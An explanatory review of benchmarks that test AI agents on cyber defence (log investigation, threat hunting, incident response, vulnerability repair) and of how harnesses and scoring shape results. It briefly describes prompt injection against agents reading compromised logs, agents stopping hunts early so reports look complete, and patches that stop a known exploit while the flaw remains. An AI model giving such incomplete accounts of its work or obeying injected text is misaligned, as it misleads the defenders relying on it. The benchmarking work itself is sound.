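# Measuring how well AI systems defend computer networks, and how reliable the tests are

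## What a cyber-defence test consists of

Cyber defence is the work of protecting an organisation's computers, networks and data from intruders. Organisations increasingly hand parts of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, it can search a log, read the results and decide where to look next. Most of the public evidence on how well agents do this comes from tests, or benchmarks. The same model can get a different benchmark score if the software, data or rules around it change.

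### The jobs defenders do

NIST (2024), the US standards institute, divides an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Defenders look for weak points in their own systems and repair them, watch logs for signs of trouble, and investigate what they find. If an intruder gets in, defenders contain the damage (for example, by cutting an infected machine off from the network), remove the intruder and restore the affected systems. Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors logs and alerts and responds to intrusions. Its analysts may also do threat hunting, searching the logs for an intrusion without an alert to start from. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals ("tactics") and the techniques used to achieve them, gives analysts a shared vocabulary.

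Benchmarks cover these jobs unevenly. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a security-tuned language model, sorted the common benchmarks by topic and found far too much application security and too little security operations. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), Cai, DeStefano and colleagues sorted existing tests into those that measure red-team work (attacking, in an exercise) and those that measure blue-team work (defending). The blue-team tests they found covered one task at a time or took the form of a competition. None covered a large incident as a SOC handles it, with several teams working at once and each depending on what the others find. They argue that combining the single-task tests would not fill the gap, because separately built tests lack those dependencies.

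Newer benchmarks come closer to this. *SecRespond* (2026) puts agents into ten cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack and defence exercises, after an intruder has broken in. Agents reliably found the problems that an alert pointed to, but struggled to look beyond the alerts and to clean up completely. IR-Bench, which *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reviews, splits an incident into sub-tasks, 130 in all, from detection through containment to recovery. Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests detection engineering, which is turning knowledge about attackers into rules that raise alerts. Much of the routine work on NIST's list, such as managing who has access to what, has no obvious counterpart in these benchmarks.

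### The parts of a test, and one run through them

The essay *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* identifies four components in most security benchmarks: an isolated target, the information the agent starts with, its tools, and a grader. For defence tests, a slightly different division is helpful: task, environment, harness, source of attacks, and scorer. The harness is the software that runs the agent, including its prompts, tools, limits, and logging.

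*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes a test with all five parts. The task is to answer 31 questions about two incidents at a fictional company, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The environment is a store of logs in Splunk, a commercial log-search product. Splunk's maker published the data for a competition between human analysts. The harness is Inspect, an open framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The attacks are recordings, so the agent cannot alter them. The scorer compares each answer with a reference answer and awards points.

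A run begins when the harness sends the model a prompt with one question, an instruction to treat the Splunk logs as its main evidence and, for 23 of the 31 questions, the answers to earlier questions. The model replies with an action, such as a search query. The harness executes the query and returns the result, and the model picks its next action. It can also search the web up to five times or look up who registered a domain. When the history fills 90% of the text the model can take in, the harness compresses it. If the model submits a wrong answer, it gets a hint, which reduces the points still available. It earns the remaining points when it answers correctly. If the run costs more than a preset cap ($2.10 for most models), the harness stops it and the question counts as failed. The researchers run each question three times and average the results.

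Several of these settings could reasonably have been different. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that including earlier answers in the prompt makes the exercise closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing an incident from scratch. The harness also capped each run at 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached the cap in 8 of its 93 runs, so its score may partly reflect that limit.

Other tests vary these parts. The attacks may come from a live opponent instead of a recording. The scorer may check for a "flag", a hidden string that proves the participant solved the task, as in capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. Flags make grading easy and nearly indisputable, but an agent that does most of the work without finding the flag scores zero, the same as one that never started. For *SecRespond*, security experts divided the tasks into 280 checkpoints, and three language models separately judge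 whether the agent met each one. This gives credit for partial work, but the judges' mistakes can affect the score.

### Testing the defender and testing the defences

The agent in the Splunk test is a defending agent, which means that it gets a defender's task and its score is meant to reflect its skill. A testing agent attacks a system, with permission, to find out how well that system is defended rather than how skilled the agent is.

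*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real software vulnerabilities that its creators tested with standard protections switched off and then on. Under a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos exploited 157 of them without the protections and 45 with them. The drop shows roughly how much the protections help, but only against that attacker and under that time limit. With six hours, the model's count without protections rose from 157 to 204.

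A failure means something different in each kind of measurement. A defending agent may fail because it lacks the skill, but also because the logs lack the evidence, the harness cut the run short, the scorer rejected a correct answer in an odd format, or the model refused to take part. Refusals alone can determine a score. On Cybench, a set of offensive CTF challenges that Kassianik and colleagues ran in the same framework, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on the Splunk questions. The researchers also recorded six provider errors, such as dropped connections, as failures for another model, reasoning that they were measuring the deployed service as a whole.

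A testing agent may fail because it is a poor attacker, even when the defences are weak. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports results from MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks. Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 of the networks under one harness. Under another, which separated planning from the execution of commands, the same model succeeded in 37 of them. An owner who saw only the weaker harness's results would have mistaken more than thirty vulnerable networks for secure ones.

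The target can also interfere with the measurement. It may contain a honeypot, which is a fake system or file that defenders place to attract and expose intruders. A testing agent may spend its whole run on the honeypot or report it as a real weakness. The target may also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to change the behaviour of an agent that reads it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces such attacks to a failure to keep instructions separate from data. Defending agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because logs and files from a compromised machine can contain text that the intruder wrote.

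For these reasons, a failed attack shows only that this agent did not get through with this harness and budget, while a confirmed successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

### Counting alarms

Much of a defending agent's work is deciding which events to flag as malicious, and three rates describe how well it does this. Recall is the share of malicious events that it flagged. Precision is the share of flagged events that were malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flagged. False alarms worsen both precision and the false-positive rate, but precision is a share of flagged events, while the false-positive rate is a share of harmless events. When malicious events are rare, an agent can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

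In a hypothetical test, an agent searches 100,000 log records, of which 100 are malicious, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of records is realistic, because *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives agents between 75,000 and 135,000 per run.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
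| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, so an analyst would have to open about twelve alarms to find each real one. Perfect recall, meaning all 100 malicious records found, would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. Accuracy is misleading here because an agent that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% of the records correctly, compared with about 99% for this agent.

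Axelsson (1999) made this point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion left traces in ten records. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms. Axelsson made clear that these frequencies were assumptions, but the argument holds whenever harmless events vastly outnumber malicious ones.

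The share of alerts that are real also affects how to read published results. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Amazon agent for triaging alerts recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, letting the other 26.6% through. If half of the incoming alerts are real, about 78% of the alerts the agent passes on will be real. If only one in twenty is real, that figure drops to 16%, even though the agent's two rates are the same.

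### From quizzes to interactive tasks

The simplest security benchmarks for language models are quizzes, with multiple-choice questions or short tasks such as matching a known vulnerability to its category. They are cheap to run and easy to mark, but their scores are less reliable than this simplicity suggests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight such benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, found that scores depend on the pipeline used to produce them. *CyberCertBench* (2026) describes a general move from broad knowledge tests towards practical ones. Much of that move came through attack exercises, first InterCode-CTF in 2023 and then Cybench in 2024, in which agents ran commands in an isolated environment until they found a flag or ran out of steps. Benchmarks that had agents investigate logs followed from 2025.

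*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, was an early attempt at a comprehensive suite. It combined a simulated network intrusion, the detection of malicious messages and websites, a threat-intelligence quiz, and the detection and repair of vulnerable code. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 81.65 out of 100, compared with 43.81 for a naive baseline.

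That average includes two perfect scores that, despite the suite's name, the model earned by attacking the simulated networks. Without them, its average falls to about 75.5. The model scored about 56 at spotting vulnerable code, where random guessing gets about 50. On repairs, no model beat a baseline that returned the vulnerable code unchanged. The scorer measured how closely the output resembled the corrected version, and since most fixes change very little, the unchanged code scored 83.24 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.18. About one-third of the website data were malicious, a far higher proportion than a SOC will see in its logs. On that mix, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 83%. If one item in a thousand were malicious, its precision would be about 1%.

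In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, published later in 2025, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues directly compared models' knowledge of security with their practical skill. They tested the models on existing quizzes and CTF challenges, along with cyber ranges and a privacy test. They reported typical scores of 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on practical work, and concluded that knowing about security does not imply being able to practise it.

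The gap between those percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing gets some answers right on a multiple-choice quiz but none on a CTF. The spread between models is stronger evidence. Four models that scored between 87% and 89% on CyberMetric, one of the quizzes, ranged from 10% to 31% on Cybench, so CyberMetric is a poor way to choose between them.

There is less evidence on defence. Cybench tests offence, and CAIBench's agents also played the attacker in the cyber ranges. CAIBench tested defence mainly through attack-and-defence CTFs, where each team protects its own vulnerable services while attacking the other team's. In 20-minute matches on ten machines, the researchers' own model, alias1, beat GPT-5 on two, tied on four and lost on four, and the services the agents were defending often degraded or went down. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also report that alias1, run in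 their own harness, scored 2.6 times as much as the next best agent. That figure compares alias1's best results from four matches with each rival's single match, and the rivals differed in both model and harness. On average, alias1's lead was smaller, at 69.6% of the points against 42.6%.

CAIBench's practical scores are already out of date. Its best model solved 46% of the Cybench challenges in its test set. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had solved 94.1% of a very similar set in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, at an average cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. The harnesses differ, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the model, but 20–50% no longer fairly describes what agents can do on such tasks.

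## Testing how well models investigate alerts and logs

Researchers who test investigation differ in how much they tell the agent before it starts. Some give it specific questions about a known incident. Others give it a store of logs and tell it to find anything malicious, or give it the disk of a machine that an intruder has already taken over. The best published scores range from about 94% with questions to about 4% without them. Most of that gap comes from what the agent knows at the start and what the scorer counts, and little of it comes from differences between models.

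### Guided questions over logs

The Splunk test that Kassianik and colleagues ran is guided, and its logs and questions come from a competition called Boss of the SOC (BOTS) v1. The 31 questions are worth 10,300 points in total, and hints reduce the points for a later correct answer.

The table gives five of the results. Each run consisted of 93 attempts, three per question.

| Model | Share of points | Questions answered correctly | Tool calls per attempt | Cost of the run |
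|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 96.8% | 6 | $28.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 95.7% | 17 | $33.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 95.7% | 3 | $32.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 90.3% | 16 | $56.42 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 82.8% | 48 | $43.50 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with about six tool calls per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than seven times as many and scored 21 points lower. GLM 4.7 Flash, the weakest model the researchers ran, earned 38.4% of the points. Every model's share of points is lower than its share of correct answers, partly because agents lost points for using hints.

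Small differences in this ranking mean little. Kassianik and colleagues ran the three GPT-5.6 models again later in July 2026, after OpenAI had verified their account, and all three scored 12 to 15 percentage points lower. Terra fell from 92.1% to 77.9%. The researchers do not attribute the drop to the verification, because the date and the provider's systems had also changed. The absolute scores should also be read with caution, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without tools or access to the logs.

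### What extra spending buys

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending raises scores on attack tasks more reliably than on investigations. To test this, they rescored finished runs on BOTS v1 and the Cybench attack challenges, counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The drop in score shows how much the spending above $0.80 had added.

| Model | Gain on Cybench (attack) | Gain on BOTS v1 (investigation) |
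|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0 points | 4.0 points |

These results give the conclusion mixed support. Two models gained more on attack and two gained more on investigation. Given the uncertainty, only three of the gains are clearly above zero: Claude Opus 4.8's and DeepSeek v4 Flash's on attack, and GPT-5.5's on investigation. DeepSeek v4 Pro could not have gained anything on Cybench, because its run there was already capped at $0.75. Some models also had little left to gain. Claude Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the BOTS points at $0.80, and GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the Cybench challenges.

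DeepSeek v4 Flash is the most informative case because it scored well below perfect on both tests and gained only on attack. When the researchers ran it on BOTS again with the spending cap doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the noise. The lower cap had barely limited the model. Attempts under it cost about $0.47 on average, no attempt that earned points cost more than $0.80, and the run with the doubled cap cost less in total. The 250-message limit was a more frequent constraint, stopping 14 of the 93 attempts. The experiment shows that this agent was not about to solve its remaining questions when the money ran out, but it does not show that more money fails to help an agent that needs it.

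Persistence helps more in attack exercises, plausibly because an agent that tries a command in a CTF can usually see whether it worked. It can then drop a bad idea and try another, and it knows it has finished when it finds the flag. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new Cybench challenges after more than 800 tool calls, while the strongest models in the Splunk investigations were close to their final scores within about 20. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra effort in those investigations often went into more searches after the agent had already missed the key field or skipped a check. The scoring adds to the difference, because a wrong answer on BOTS triggers a hint that deducts points, while Cybench allows three submissions without a penalty.

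### How much a question gives away

Guided questions can reveal part of what an analyst would have to discover in a real incident. For example, "What is the IP address that carried out the port scan?" reveals that somebody scanned the network for open services. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this effect with SIABench, a set of 25 incidents and 229 questions collected from websites that train junior analysts. The evidence includes recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, malicious files and phishing emails.

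A SOC expert with more than 25 years of experience pointed out that many of the original questions rested on assumptions, and the researchers rewrote them. They replaced the question about the port scan with one about whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from which address. They stopped telling the agent how many suspicious addresses to look for or what kind of script the attacker had used. They removed questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. Because solutions to these exercises are public, they also changed company names and file names that might prompt a model to recall an answer.

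In the second part of SIABench, the agent has to sort 135 alerts into real and false ones. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models and found steady progress over 18 months. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than earlier models, especially on the harder incidents, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Results on exercises published after the models' training had ended supported these findings. However, even the rewritten questions direct the agent's attention, since an agent that reads a question about port scanning knows that port scanning is worth checking.

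ExCyTIn-Bench uses questions generated automatically from security logs, as Kassianik and colleagues describe it. The logs fill 57 tables and come from a controlled environment in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A graph links related pieces of evidence in the logs, and a language model writes each question from a pair of them, giving one as background and asking for the other. The agent queries the tables to find the answer. This method produced 7,542 questions whose answers can be traced to particular logs, and it also works on new logs. The best model earned an average reward of 0.606 out of 1. The method guarantees that a path through the evidence connects the background to the answer, which a real analyst following a lead can't assume.

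CyberSOCEval (2025), by Deason, Bali and colleagues, leaves even less of the investigation to the model. Its two parts cover malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence, meaning reports on attackers and their methods. The comparison of benchmarks in *SecRespond* lists it as needing neither several investigative steps nor evidence from several files. A good score would therefore show that a model can interpret evidence it is given, but not that it could have found that evidence in a large store of logs.

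### Hunting without questions

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* gives the agent no questions to answer. Chona and colleagues started from public recordings of 106 attack procedures, which cover 86 of the detailed techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. A simulator combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts their times and disguises the names in them, so that an agent cannot rely on having seen the originals. The harness loads the resulting Windows logs into a database. The agent searches them using SQL, a standard database language, and submits the exact timestamp of each event it considers malicious. The scorer compares these timestamps with a list derived from Sigma rules, detection rules that defenders share in a common format.

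Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 campaigns in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No run of any model found them all. The researchers set a pass mark of 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they regard as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised in a SOC. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

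A model can find half of the events for five tactics and still miss 96% of all events. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, reports a similar contrast. In its own larger trial, Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, while Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that it found 4.49% of the flags. Uneven numbers of events per tactic could produce such a gap. Suppose an intrusion leaves 10 records of password theft and 1,000 of network scanning, and an agent flags 9 of the password records and 20 of the scanning records. Its recall is 90% for password theft and 2% for scanning, an average of 46%, but it has flagged only 29 of 1,010 events, or just under 3%.

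Which figure matters depends on what the defender needs. One well-chosen record of password theft may be enough to start a response, and an analyst would rarely write down the timestamp of every scanning attempt. During cleanup, however, missing an event can mean missing a compromised machine. The researchers derived the list of correct answers from detection rules, so conventional software loaded with the same rules should find nearly everything on it. The test shows that the agents did not match what good rules would catch. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle attacks that no rule covers, which are a large part of why analysts hunt for threats.

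Simbian's trial covered 11 models in more than 880 runs, with up to 50 queries per hunt, and none of the models passed. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% of the flags for $0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 found about three times as many, but its runs cost $17.98 on average, nearly 95 times as much. Black Hat MEA also notes that some models treated the hunt as finished and stopped with queries left over. This is more worrying than running out of queries, since a person reading the agent's report might conclude that the hunt was complete.

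Simbian has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI agents for SOC work and threat hunting. Its founder and chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's three authors. In the announcement, Kumar says that models need a sophisticated harness to defend well, which is what Simbian offers, and that the company has reached 95% accuracy in its customers' networks. That figure can't be compared with the 3.8% because it comes from different data and probably a different measure. The low scores could still be accurate, since the scoring is mechanical and the researchers offer the benchmark and the records of the hunts on request. But the agents ran in a simple loop, and the harness comparison on MHBench showed how much a better harness can change what the same model achieves. The scores also date from April 2026, and the models tested are several releases old.

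### Starting from a lead

Most real investigations start with a clue, such as an odd web request or a strange login, rather than a precise question or no lead at all. The analyst has to find out whether the clue matters. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this situation. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled intruder who stays in a network for a long time. The researchers reconstructed 56 APT attacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records around them, compared with eight attacks and under a million rows in ExCyTIn-Bench. Fewer than 7 in 10,000 of the records belong to the attacks.

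The agent receives three leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity, and is not told which is which. It runs a prescribed query on each lead, then decides where to search next. At the end, it writes a report that must cite specific records for every attack step it claims.

Scoring such a report is harder than checking a timestamp because a single record often proves little. One record may show that process number 4120 created a file, while another shows which program had that number. Wang and colleagues therefore specified which combinations of records are sufficient proof for each action in an attack. With full logs, 70.1% of the provable actions need at least two records. The scorer counts the actions that the available logs can prove, those for which the agent's queries returned proof, and those that the final report proves with the records it cites.

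The main comparison used ten of the attacks and seven versions of the logs, some with sources or records missing. On average across 11 models and all seven versions, the agents' queries returned proof for 44.3% of the provable actions, but their reports cited proof for only 25.0%. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra retrieved proof for 80.3% of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%, while the prescribed queries alone returned proof for 16.4%. Retrieval is a generous measure because it counts any record a query returned, whether or not the model read it or understood its importance.

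Changing the logs also changed which actions the agents documented, even though the average score stayed about the same. When the researchers removed the network records and kept only those from individual machines, the share of actions with proof in the reports fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%, counting only actions that both sets of logs could prove. But 35.5% of the actions that the agents had documented with full logs dropped out of their reports, and other actions took their place. Some of this turnover is probably normal variation between runs rather than an effect of the missing records.

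In one case, an agent with the reduced logs queried a web-access source that no longer existed and never found a suspicious file, although the records proving where the file came from were still there. In 27.3% of the losses, the agent had retrieved the proof but left part of it out of the report. Fixing those losses requires better report writing rather than more searching.

### Investigating a compromised machine

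To build *SecRespond*, researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology attacked ten cloud machines over a real network, using real vulnerabilities and weak settings. They then saved a read-only copy of each machine's disk. The agent receives this copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The researchers arranged for 30–40% of the attacker's actions to set off alerts. The rest left only traces such as changed files and settings, so an agent that only follows up the alerts will miss most of what happened.

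The agent writes reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the machine's configuration, along with a plan for repairing the damage, which it does not carry out. At each of the 280 checkpoints, it can earn up to three detection points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and tracing the problem to the right cause. It can earn two more for planning a correct and complete repair. For example, an agent that notices a scheduled task restarting a malicious program, but recommends deleting only the task, would get credit for the discovery and lose credit for the incomplete repair. The researchers average the scores from the three judge models.

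Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, and GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. Agents typically recommended stopping the malicious process or deleting its file, but not replacing the stolen passwords, blocking the intruder's outgoing connection or checking that the business's services still worked.

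The researchers stress how much the agents missed beyond the alerts, but the agents did much better than a traditional scanner. The scanner earned 43.6% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and network addresses, while the average model earned 75.4%. For persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder survive a restart or a cleanup, the scanner earned 2.1% and the average model earned 58.8%. Even so, the agents were not thorough enough for an owner to trust the machine again, and none of them fully solved any of the ten cases.

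Claude Opus 4.7's first place depends on how its refusal is scored. It refused a case about a self-spreading malicious software package, so its averages cover only the other nine cases. On those nine, it leads the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. If the refused case counted as zero, the average of its detection and planning scores would drop from 72.4% to about 65%, and it would fall to seventh.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the three judges, so it graded its own reports. Another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished second from last, so being a judge did not guarantee a good result. Averaging the three judges' scores limits each judge's influence, but it would not correct a preference all three might share, such as a preference for long reports. Alibaba also develops four of the models tested. Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.7 Plus placed near the top but did not win, while the older Qwen3.6 Plus and Qwen3.5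 Plus finished well below them.

### Why 94% and 4% can both be right

The four main tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS v1 | A question, often with earlier answers, and hints after mistakes | One correct answer per question | 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| SecRespond | A disk, alerts and scan results | Discoveries and repairs described in reports | 79.0% detection, 65.7% planning (Claude Opus 4.7) |
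| APTInvestBench | Three leads, one of them real | Records that prove each action in the attack | Proof retrieved for 80.3% of actions with full logs (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Logs and a general briefing | The exact time of each malicious event | 3.8% of events (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The difference in scores must come from the tests, not from Claude Opus 4.8 being newer than Claude Opus 4.6, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% for detection in *SecRespond* but only 3.8% in the open hunt of *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. Three other models took both tests, and they scored between about 55% and 62% for detection in SecRespond. On BOTS v1, even the weakest model scored ten times as high a percentage as the best model in the open hunt.

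A model can find a handful of malicious items among tens of thousands of harmless ones when it knows what sort of thing to look for. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five models on separate tasks, one for each kind of attacker activity. The persistence task contained five malicious items and about 34,500 harmless ones. One model found all five malicious items with no false alarms. The others found between one and three, with at most two false alarms. Five items are too few for a precise estimate of how well models do this.

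The BOTS questions supply that knowledge. The agent learns from them that an incident took place, and they break it into 31 steps, with hints and the answers to earlier steps. Unlike in BOTS, an agent in an open hunt has to decide for itself whether anything happened, which part of the attack to pursue next, and when it has found enough. Any of these decisions can cause it to miss a whole stage of the attack.

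The scoring rule widens the gap further. If an attacker scans a web server and leaves 500 records, all with the same address, an agent can get full credit on a BOTS question by reading one record and naming the address. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, an agent that understood the scan equally well but flagged only 20 of the records would have a recall of 4%. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from scoring and how much from real failures to find the attack. To separate the two, researchers would have to give one agent the same incident repeatedly, removing the hints, the earlier answers and the questions one at a time, and score its findings both ways.

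Both results are still useful to someone choosing a tool. A BOTS score near 94% suggests that an agent could help an analyst who already knows what to ask, although the data are old and public. The 3.8% result is a reason not to rely on a model in a simple harness to search a network's logs unsupervised and report everything an intruder did.

### Is defence harder for models than attack?

In Simbian's announcement, Kumar concludes from *Cyber Defense Benchmark* that defence is "fundamentally harder than offense", because a defender has to reason from noisy and partial evidence while an attacker acts against a known target. The argument has some merit. An attacker's exploit either works or fails, but a defender who finds nothing more in the logs, like the models that ended their hunts early, cannot tell whether nothing is left to find or the search missed something.

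However, the scores do not establish the general claim. The closest available comparison is from Kassianik and colleagues, who ran both the attack challenges and the Splunk investigation in one framework. Refusals distort the attack scores of the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Fable 5. Of the other 12 models, eight scored higher on the investigation than on the attack challenges. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 93.9% on the investigation and 76.2% on the attack challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and 94.1%. Two of the eight had tighter budgets for the attack challenges, and for two others the difference was about one point.

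These results do not show that defence is easier, either. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, because whoever writes the tasks decides how hard they are. Making the Cybench challenges harder or removing the hints from BOTS could reverse which test each model scores higher on. The comparison does show that models don't fail at every task labelled defensive.

Attack and defense tests also set different pass marks. An attacking agent solves a Cybench challenge by finding one flag, and it can ignore every other weakness in the system. To pass *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, an agent has to find at least half of the events for every tactic. Attack scores would be much lower if an agent had to list every weakness in a network and failed whenever it missed most of one category. The difference is partly realistic, because an intruder may need only one way in, while a defender who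 overlooks one persistence mechanism may have to start again. But this difference in goals would affect human experts as well, so it does not show that models are worse at defensive reasoning.

Whether an agent can check its own progress may matter more than whether it is attacking or defending. Some defensive work offers clear feedback. In November 2026 GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet attacks, launched an index of 46 models on 145 defensive problems, including writing rules that detect an attack. The scorer runs each rule against recorded data, and an agent with similar recordings could do the same before submitting. Some attack work, such as searching a system for a weakness that may not exist, offers little feedback. Kumar's explanation fits open hunting well, because nothing in the logs marks the end of the search, but it fits the guided questions poorly, because an agent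 learns at once that an answer is wrong. Contests in which one agent attacks a network while another defends it would allow a fairer comparison, because both would work on the same machines at the same time.

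## Testing how well models repair vulnerable software

An agent that repairs software can check its progress more easily than one that searches logs. It can rebuild the program, rerun the exploit (the input or script that takes advantage of the flaw) and see whether the exploit still works. Researchers score repairs in much the same way, and on some recent benchmarks the best agents stop the known exploit more than nine times out of ten. Far fewer of their patches pass when the scorer also tries related exploits or closely examines how the repaired program behaves.

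### How a repair is scored

The agent usually receives the source code of a program with a flaw and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The scorer then makes three checks. It builds the patched program, and the build fails if the new code contains a basic error. It runs the known exploit, which should no longer work. Finally, it tests the program's normal functions, because an agent could pass the first two checks by deleting the vulnerable feature.

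A patch can pass all three checks and leave the flaw in place. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that lets users read files outside the shared folder. Suppose the download and preview functions both have this flaw, and the known exploit uses the download function. If an agent fixes only the download function, the server builds, the exploit fails, and ordinary downloads and previews still work, but an attacker can still read private files through the preview function.

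Stricter benchmarks therefore also test patches against related exploits. *LiLCVE*, a set of 116 repair tasks from *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), covers flaws in software that relies on language models. The patched software must build, block several variants of the attack and pass every functionality test. When an attack depends on the output of the software's language model, the scorer replays fixed text so that random variation in the output does not decide the result.

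*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real case of an incomplete repair in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments (input values), the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated one of them as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

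The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, where the program had crashed. The check stopped the known exploit, but a similar operation on another type of data still caused the memory error. The compiler also kept producing bad instructions, so some programs could silently give wrong results.

Agents often patch the place where a program crashes. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark that tests each repair with one exploit. In 92 of those tasks, the developers' repair was outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches changed a listed function. Some of those patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good fix, but passing the exploit test doesn't show which ones are.

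### BountyBench and the price of a fix

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) builds its tasks from bug bounties, which are rewards organisations pay for reporting or fixing flaws. It covers 25 real systems and 40 bounties worth $10 to $30,485. Each bounty provides three tasks. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw without being told what to look for, and prove it with an exploit. In Exploit, it receives a description of the flaw and has to attack it. In Patch, it receives the description and has to repair the code.

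One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Any user could delete another organisation's project, because the delete command checked the project's number but not its owner. One agent fixed this by adding a check that the project belongs to the user's organisation. The scorer restarted Lunary with the new code, tested functions such as login and registration, and tried again to delete another organisation's project.

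Running a working exploit against a patch is a much better test than measuring how closely the patch resembles the correct code. No model beat unchanged vulnerable code on DefenderBench's resemblance score, but unchanged code gets zero in BountyBench because the exploit still works. BountyBench also uses patches to test exploits. In its Detect task, an agent succeeds if its exploit works on the original system and fails on a copy in which the researchers have repaired a particular flaw, or if the exploit does obvious damage, such as taking the server down. An agent that exploited a subtle flaw the researchers did not know about would earn nothing.

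The researchers tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Codex CLI and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Bounties for fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $14,422 |
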